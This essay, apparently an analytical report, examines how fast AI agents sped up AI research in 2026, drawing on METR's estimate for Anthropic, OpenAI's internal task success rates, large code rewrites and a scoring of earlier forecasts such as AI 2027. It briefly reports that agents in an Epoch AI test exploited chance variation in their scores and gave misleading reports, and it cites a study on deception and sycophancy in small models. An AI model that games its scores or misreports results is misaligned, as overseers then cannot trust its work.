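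In August 2026, agents did much better on a different kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

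This was real research with a useful result, so the gap between engineering and research is not absolute. But people had already identified the ten problems and found ways to measure them. With a good measurement, an agent can make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. If a share q of its ideas work, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − q)^n

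Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas works, but only one in twenty of an agent's. For a 90% chance of success, the researcher needs to test 11 ideas and the agent needs to test 45. The difference hardly matters if each test takes an hour on one processor, but if each takes a week on most of a company's hardware, the agent would need most of a year and the researcher less than three months. The search also needs a measurement that reliably identifies which idea worked, and in Epoch AI's test agents were ready to exploit chance variation in their scores.

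### How METR measured the pace at Anthropic

Tests of single agents can't show how much a company's research speeds up when its staff use many of them. By September 2026, in its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) was asking directly whether AI had dramatically accelerated research at Anthropic. In November, it tried to answer that question from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

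The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. For models from all developers together, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

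METR's broader conclusion that the pace of progress had roughly doubled applies to capabilities on well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times its earlier level, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. AI's factor would be about 1.2 if the overall pace rose to 1.3 times its earlier level, METR's lower figure, and about 2.1 if it rose to 3 times, its upper figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

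This matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration." Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that progress meets the threshold if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

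### Whether research can speed up while judgement lags

The two sets of results are compatible, because people at Anthropic can supply the judgement that agents lack. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) likewise argues that automated coding speeds up everyone who works on AI. Failing a test of research taste is therefore weak evidence that AI can't speed up research.

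Anthropic's data on code suggest how large the effect could be. Its engineers now merge about eight times as much code as they did before AI, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A simple version of the economic assumption used earlier for coding trials gives a similar answer. If coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work, eight times as much code multiplies that value by 8^(1/3), or 2.

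Making researchers more productive does not speed up research by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a claimed fourfold gain to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It calls a gain that large very unlikely. Even if employees worked that fast, they would still compete for the same processors and wait for the same training runs.

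Faster progress on benchmarks is not reliable evidence of better judgement either, since a company could double its progress on them while its models' research taste barely changed. METR's figure is for well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest to train on. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that progress might have accelerated less on work that is harder to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, though it had too little data to rule it out.

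There are some signs that agents now need less direction. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But these are only coding tasks, and in June METR thought Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

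If judgement continues to lag, people's time will limit how far research can accelerate. A researcher who needs an hour to check each result can use about 40 results in a working week, however many the agents produce. Misleading reports like those in Epoch AI's test slow the checking. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight the analysis gave to the time people spend choosing and checking research.

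## How agents perform in real projects

Staff at AI companies give agents research tasks every day, and in 2026 OpenAI began publishing estimates of how often the agents finish them. These tasks come from people who need the work done, so they probably include more of the complications that benchmarks leave out. But staff choose which tasks to hand over, and an AI model judges the results.

### OpenAI's estimates

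OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, describes how much coding agents speed up the company's research and where they still do badly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
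| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In its summary of Udinmwen's 2026 article on the report, TechRadar presented the 25% success rate as a 75% failure rate. The figure doesn't support that claim, because agents may have finished some of the remaining tasks with help.

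An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), explains how the company first made such estimates. An AI agent examined records of delegated work and judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

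An agent's success rate can change a lot depending on whether it includes work done with help. If agents finish 25 of 100 tasks alone and another 35 after someone corrects them, their success rate is 25% without the corrected tasks and 60% with them. The November figures count only tasks that agents finished alone. They also come from an updated method, so they can't simply be added to the September series.

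Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the estimates in either direction. If 40 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 remain uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Open-ended tasks are probably the hardest to judge, so even data from real work may overrepresent tasks with a clear result.

Agents can also look better at long tasks than they are if the human times are overestimated. When METR used a language model to estimate how long its own staff's work would have taken without AI, the estimates tended to be too high. If OpenAI's estimates have the same bias, some of its "four-to-eight-hour" tasks take people less than four hours.

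In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition allows for direction and sets no success rate, an agent can meet it and still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

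### How delegation changes the success rate

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. As people come to trust agents, they may hand over harder work, which can hide an improvement. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks in each of two months:

| | Easy tasks | Success on easy tasks | Hard tasks | Success on hard tasks | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
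| First month | 80 | 60% | 20 | 10% | 48 + 2 = 50 |
| Second month | 40 | 80% | 60 | 30% | 32 + 18 = 50 |

The agents improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task, but the overall success rate stayed at 50% because the mix shifted toward the harder kind. If the mix had stayed as it was in the first month, the rate would have risen to 70%.

Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem, since tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. The pass rate for tasks of a given length can rise even if the agents haven't improved. Suppose agents always pass half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that suit them and 5% of those that don't. If 40% of the delegated tasks suit them, they pass 23% overall. If researchers learn what to delegate and the share of suitable tasks rises to 91%, the agents pass 46%. These two pass rates match OpenAI's figures for March and October.

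A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, especially since OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. But a smaller shift could explain part of the rise. At the success rates OpenAI reported for the two kinds of work, moving one task in ten from model-serving code to monitoring would raise the overall success rate by about 5 points.

OpenAI could measure how much its agents improve by saving a sample of requests from March, with the files and systems as they were then, and testing October's agents on them. It could also publish success rates for a fixed mix of tasks. Either would be more informative than extending the current series of figures.

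### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In an article of 21 November, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark trends overstate what agents can do. He compares the time horizons at 80% success that benchmarks imply with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. Google's data come from the model card for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

METR's chart can't supply the benchmark side of this comparison directly, because it leaves out many models and becomes unreliable at long horizons. Naam therefore estimated horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index. A conversion of this kind starts with models that have both an index score and a horizon measured by METR. The simplest version fits a straight line through them:

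log₂ h = a + C/k

Here h is the time horizon, C is the index score, and k is the number of index points per doubling of the horizon. Once a and k are fitted to the data, any model's index score gives an estimate of its horizon.

| Source of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores of matching models | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
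| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| Index scores of the best models on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row is based on an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would under the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend.

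The success rates that OpenAI reported allow a rough check. In METR's formula, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) on a task of length t are (h/t)^b, where h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. On a doubling scale, the midpoints of the two task-length bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October the odds were 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.54 for the longer ones, so doubling the length divided the odds by 1.58. That makes b about 0.66, and h can then be calculated from the formula.

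| Time horizon calculated from OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are close to Naam's and barely grew. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, near the pace on METR's own tasks. Agents inside OpenAI therefore seem to have become able to finish much longer tasks some of the time, but only slightly more reliable on short ones.

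That conclusion is fragile because both success rates for October are below 50% and the 80% horizon is well outside the range they cover. If the agents had passed 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, the fitted curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes. Any change in delegation would also affect it.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three objections. One is that the Epoch index may be a poor way to convert benchmark scores into time horizons. The index includes tests of knowledge and mathematics, and a model can gain points on those without getting better at long tasks. The conversion also has to extend beyond the task lengths that METR can measure reliably. A 26.7-hour horizon at 80% success would be longer than nearly all the tasks in version 1.1 of METR's collection.

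Only a very large error in the conversion could account for the whole gap, though. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings. If each doubling corresponds to five index points, the models' index scores would have to be 25 points too high, which is more than the 20-point difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the companies' internal results with the best models from anywhere. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because those use matching models. But agents at Anthropic may do better on delegated work than agents elsewhere, and Naam had little data to rule that out. He criticises Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI.

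Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It measures how work is divided, so it can't be converted into a success rate or a time horizon.

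The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. A researcher may ask an agent for something that needs a password it doesn't have, or for an improvement that doesn't exist. If a share u of the delegated tasks is impossible, METR's formula becomes

P(t) = (1 − u)/(1 + (t/h)^b)

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours on possible tasks and a slope of 1, its 80% horizon is 4 hours when every task is possible, 2 hours when 10% are impossible, and 12 minutes when 19% are. When 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon, because its success rate stays below 80% at every task length.

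Impossible tasks could therefore produce a horizon as short as the one Naam calculated, but they can't explain all of OpenAI's results. If 19% of tasks were impossible, the agent in this example would still pass 68% of three-hour tasks, whereas OpenAI's agents passed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. It would help to know how often researchers would have finished the same tasks themselves, since some of the ideas they try fail no matter who does the work.

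Naam's comparison may also mix times for people who know a system with times for people who don't. METR's times are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small test. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know its systems, correcting for this difference alone would reduce the ratio from 33 to between about 2 and 7. The remaining gap would be much weaker evidence against METR's measurements and stronger evidence against treating METR's hours as an expert's.

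Naam's argument is therefore strongest as a warning about reliability. An employer who sees a benchmark horizon of many hours and leaves an agent alone with that much work will often be disappointed. The comparison is weaker evidence of slow progress, because the rates OpenAI reported roughly doubled or more in seven months. Naam credits METR with understanding the gap between benchmarks and real work, and points to the update by Kinniment and colleagues as an attempt to narrow it.

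### Agent activity and research output

Companies can count how much their staff use agents more easily than they can judge the results. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The Rundown AI reports that the average in October was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400, and the 90th-percentile researcher's was worth $23,000.

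eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. An agent that goes in circles all night adds to the total. Spending can also rise because researchers switch to more expensive models. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had grown considerably too.

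Some evidence comes more directly from people's work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix faulty experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, and developers in METR's trials badly misjudged how much AI helped them, but the survey result still suggests that agents have some use outside benchmarks.

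In interviews, OpenAI researchers complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. High-level planning made up a very small share of what agents wrote between January and August.

Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is more cautious. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in October, though some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. Both findings are compatible with OpenAI's data, since agents can take over many tasks before the whole process gets much faster.

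OpenAI is also an unusual workplace, where staff have early access to models, huge budgets and colleagues who build the tools. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI and three universities of how people use Codex, which analysed the company's employees separately from outside organisations and individual users. The employees' results are a better guide to what agents can do with good support than to what they would do in an ordinary office.

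### Two large rewrites

Agents have also finished projects far larger than any task in these data. Jarred Sumner describes one in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Claude translated its code, about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days under one engineer's supervision.

GitHub used agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, according to the newsletter Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). The rebuild took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer directed most of the work, with support from a team. That engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

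An agent that reaches 80% success only on tasks of a few minutes can still do this, because the existing program removes much of the difficulty. It already shows what the new version must do, so nobody has to write a full specification. Engineers can run both versions on the same input, compare the results, and reuse any tests that check the program's outward behaviour. The work also divides into files and components, so several agents can work at once and a mistake in one part needn't ruin the rest.

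Suppose a program has 1,000 parts and an agent translates each one correctly 80% of the time. About 200 parts would be wrong, and nobody would know which without tests. If the agent uses tests to find the faults and repairs half of the remaining ones in each round, fewer than one is left after eight rounds. In practice, the agent would fail to fix some faults, and the supervising engineer would have to deal with them.

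The Bun port depended heavily on automatic checking. One engineer would have had to read about 49,000 lines a day, or 81 a minute for ten hours, to get through all the old code in 11 days. The port could therefore contain faults that the checks don't cover, as well as the kind of poor code quality that led maintainers to reject many working patches in METR's study.

Two successes also don't establish a success rate, because companies rarely publicise rewrites they abandon. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, since GitHub sells Copilot and Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025. Still, the finished programs are strong evidence that agents can contribute to very long projects when people choose the goal and a machine can check each step. Building a product with no earlier version to copy would be a much harder test, because someone would first have to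 decide what it should do.

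## What each side predicted and what happened

Dated forecasts are a harder test of each side's view than explanations of results already known. People on every side have made such forecasts since early 2025, though those who trust the trend have made far more than the sceptics.

The most detailed forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) did the same for predictions by a wider group that included AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). On the sceptical side, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*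 (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits METR's data with a curve that flattens out.

### Forecasts of test results

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: AI can automate "many software tasks that currently take humans a month" | March 2025 | March 2030 | Not due, but ahead of schedule |
| AI 2027: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | Missed: the best score was 74.5% |
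| ryan_greenblatt: horizons double about every 170 days and reach two weeks | August 2025 | Start of 2028 | Not due, but growth has been faster |
| Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined: an 80% horizon of 3 hours | 2025 | End of 2026 | Too low: models reached it in April |
| Cotra: a longest 50% horizon of 24 hours | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Probably too low |
| Ge and colleagues: horizons level off after about July 2026 | February 2026 | Second half of 2026 | Wrong so far |
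| Cotra: a 50% horizon of over 100 hours | March 2026 | End of 2026 | Not due and not yet reached |
| Marcus: Mythos scores under 20% on the Remote Labor Index | May 2026 | No date | Probably right |

Some of these outcomes depend on current horizons, which are uncertain. In November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a work week, so the calculations here assume a 50% horizon of 40 hours. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human completion times affect the doubling time much less than the horizon itself, so forecasts of growth can be scored more reliably than forecasts of a particular horizon.

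METR's forecast has the most time left. A working month is 167 hours, about two doublings above 40 hours. Agents would reach that length in mid-2027 at the recent pace of 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2028 at the original pace of seven months. Agents may take longer to automate many month-long tasks than to pass half of them in a test, but the forecast leaves at least two years for that.

### AI 2027's milestones

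AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The score was still about 81% in February 2026, when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. Forecasters in a survey also overestimated the score, predicting 88% for the end of 2025.

The scenario's forecast of time horizons is harder to score because its published graph contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind it. Readers saw only the published curve in April 2025, so it is fair to judge the forecast too fast.

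Across all their measures, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that actual progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, events that take a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them.

A scenario's dates can also differ from its authors' expectations. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Lifland's own median for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was 2030, so it would be unfair to count every delay in the scenario as a mistake by the whole team.

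### Greenblatt's and Cotra's revisions

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought AI agents' time horizons might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Very early automation of AI research had seemed to require a large jump, which had not happened, so Greenblatt lowered the probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

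That revision now seems to have moved the forecast in the wrong direction. With a doubling every 170 days, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to between 15 and 16 hours by late November 2026, well short of 40. Greenblatt also gave only a 25% chance that agents would do one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, because horizons would have to double every 96 days. The latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, so the pace Greenblatt considered unlikely in August 2025 is now only slightly faster than the measured trend.

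Cotra made the opposite revision. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, higher than the trend because growth might have sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast "much too conservative". Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached five, and Cotra found it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

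Whether the January forecast was too low depends on which tasks count. Fithian notes that METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR estimated that model's horizon as "at least" 16 hours. If the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November count, agents have passed Cotra's median and are near the top of the original range.

Cotra's new guess of over 100 hours may have been an overcorrection. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the recent pace. A model that METR has not yet measured could still pass 100 hours by the end of December.

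### The flattening curve

Many technologies grow quickly at first and then level off, following an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models:

h(d) = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is a model's release date, and γ, δ₁ and δ₂ are numbers chosen to fit the data. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where h is half its ceiling γ. Ge and colleagues put that point at 6 June 2025. The longest horizons measured at that time were around two hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours.

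Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already passed that ceiling with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper came out.

The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They fitted the sigmoid by minimising errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithms of the horizons. Without logarithms, predicting twice GPT-2's horizon is an error of two seconds and predicting twice GPT-5's is an error of more than two hours, so a few recent models largely determine the curve.

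Their main argument uses a more complicated model, in which an agent's horizon depends on two technologies:

h = γ₁B(d) × (1 + γ₂R(d))

B is the ability of the basic language model, and R is the benefit of training it to reason step by step. Each follows a separate sigmoid, and the forecasting model multiplies the two. Gains from reasoning can therefore sustain growth just as the basic models stop improving, so the combined growth looks exponential for a while. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecasting model's predictions stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

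No such plateau had appeared by November, which counts against the fitted curve. But Ge and colleagues said that another breakthrough could keep growth going, so a continuing trend can't refute their underlying idea unless they specify what would count as a breakthrough. They also said they were showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, not making a rigorous forecast of their own.

### What other sceptics predicted

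In their 2025 criticism of METR's chart, Marcus and Davis wrote only that software "might be very different from other domains" when it came to the trend, which no result could contradict. This is sometimes read as a forecast that the trend would not extend beyond software. A reader of Transformer recalled Marcus saying so and thought METR's study of other fields had probably proved him wrong. A firm forecast that progress would stall elsewhere would have failed, since scores on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

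Marcus's forecast for Mythos on that index was much more precise. It was probably right, since the best published score two months later was 15.8%, for a different model. But by November the best score was more than twice his upper limit, so his forecast for Mythos was a poor guide to the rest of the year.

Marcus did worse at predicting progress in mathematics. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 the kind of progress AI has since made on open mathematical problems, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, though formal validation could take several years. Others had also expected slower progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would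 solve such a problem was about 2054. Todd himself had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

In January, Cotra also expected that by the end of the year AI would probably still be unable to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal could publish. By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Anyone who doubted how far AI could go on verifiable work was badly wrong. But these results don't contradict the view that progress is narrow, because mathematicians can check proofs, and programs can check many of them too.

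Kapoor and Narayanan have made fewer testable claims. They expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, which can't be checked yet. They also describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended work, but give no date or measure for it.

### Predictions of hidden ability

People who think tests understate agents' abilities have mostly made claims about the present rather than predictions. METR called its 2025 results a lower bound but didn't estimate how much longer the true time horizons might be, so nobody can score that claim. In later tests, commercial scaffolds made little difference on METR's tasks, but larger token budgets made a big difference on AISI's hacking tasks.

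In March 2026, Cotra made the more definite claim that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. The later rewrites of Bun and GitHub's agent software support this, but two supervised projects can't establish a 50% success rate on such tasks.

METR's old tasks could no longer measure the best agents, and its longer tasks tested whether those agents could do much more than the old ones had shown. If the trend of doubling every four months had continued from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, it would have reached about 40 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. METR's result was close to that.

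### Forecasts of effects in the world

Company leaders made some of the boldest forecasts about AI's effects. The AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website, grades the best known of these along with forecasts by other public figures. By August 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of 12 entries and marked 4 as missed. In March 2025, Anthropic gave the US government its official forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research examined and doubted this forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

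| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI: AI agents join the workforce | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code | Early 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, according to the AI Forecast Ledger |
| Anthropic: AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Not due |
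| AI 2027: OpenAI's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | April 2025 | End of 2025 | Slightly too low: about $20 billion |
| AI 2027: the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year | April 2025 | September 2026 | Too low: about $65 billion, at Anthropic |
| AI 2027: China merges its AI projects | April 2025 | Mid-2026 | Missed |
| Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment yet | 2025 | 2026 | Right so far |

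Altman's forecast is too vague to judge firmly, because people can disagree about when an agent has joined the workforce. Amodei's may have been more early than wrong, since AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within 6 months usually took 6 to 18 months.

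AI 2027 predicted that agents in 2025 would impress people in selected examples but prove unreliable in practice and struggle to attract users outside coding and research, which is largely what happened. AI companies' revenue grew faster than even this scenario predicted, but revenue is poor evidence of autonomy because customers also pay for tools they supervise closely.

The lack of large economic effects can't settle the dispute either. Kapoor and Narayanan expected it because they think organisations change slowly. Most people who expected rapid AI progress also thought 2026 was too soon for such effects.

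### Who changed their minds, and why

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its main milestone for coding is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that the AI 2027 team moved its dates for a similar milestone later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

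Part of that change came from new METR data, which persuaded the forecasters that horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months rather than every five and a half. Another part came from Kokotajlo's judgement of Opus 4.6, which impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he expected an Automated Coder to need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

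By August, the group had begun to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u is the uplift today, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and the part above 1 doubles every T months, the wait is

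T × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for T. The formula then gives 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, for a date of May 2028. This method doesn't require defining a one-year task, but estimates of uplift rest partly on staff surveys, and developers in trials have badly misjudged their own speed.

The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the forecast in AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive version of their model.

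An outcome that unlikely should shake confidence in a model. Suppose a forecaster was 80% sure of a model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and 20% sure of a rival that gave it 40%. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster's confidence in the original should fall to

(0.8 × 0.04)/(0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 29%

But the factor of 1.7 depends partly on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. At the low end of METR's range, the factor would be about 1.2, which would have been far less surprising. In August, AI's effect on research had been one of the measures on which progress was furthest behind the scenario. The fast reversal since then could reflect a real change or the uncertainty of these estimates.

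Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In June 2025, Patel had argued that it was hard to get ordinary human-like work out of language models. Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting to METR's report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace.

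Sceptics have changed their views less. Marcus stopped arguing about METR's vertical axis and concentrated on reliability. In November, Naam used company data to argue that AI 2027's horizons were already more than 100 times too long for real research work.

### What 2027 will test

Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance at somewhat under 50%. Lifland and colleagues define the milestone as the point at which a company would rather have AI do its research alone than rely on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. No company is likely to try both, so people may still disagree in December 2027 about whether AI has reached the milestone.

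The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which is closer to a claim about general autonomy. This forecast would be easier to check, because such an AI should complete nearly all the projects on the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, and the best agent so far has completed 41%.
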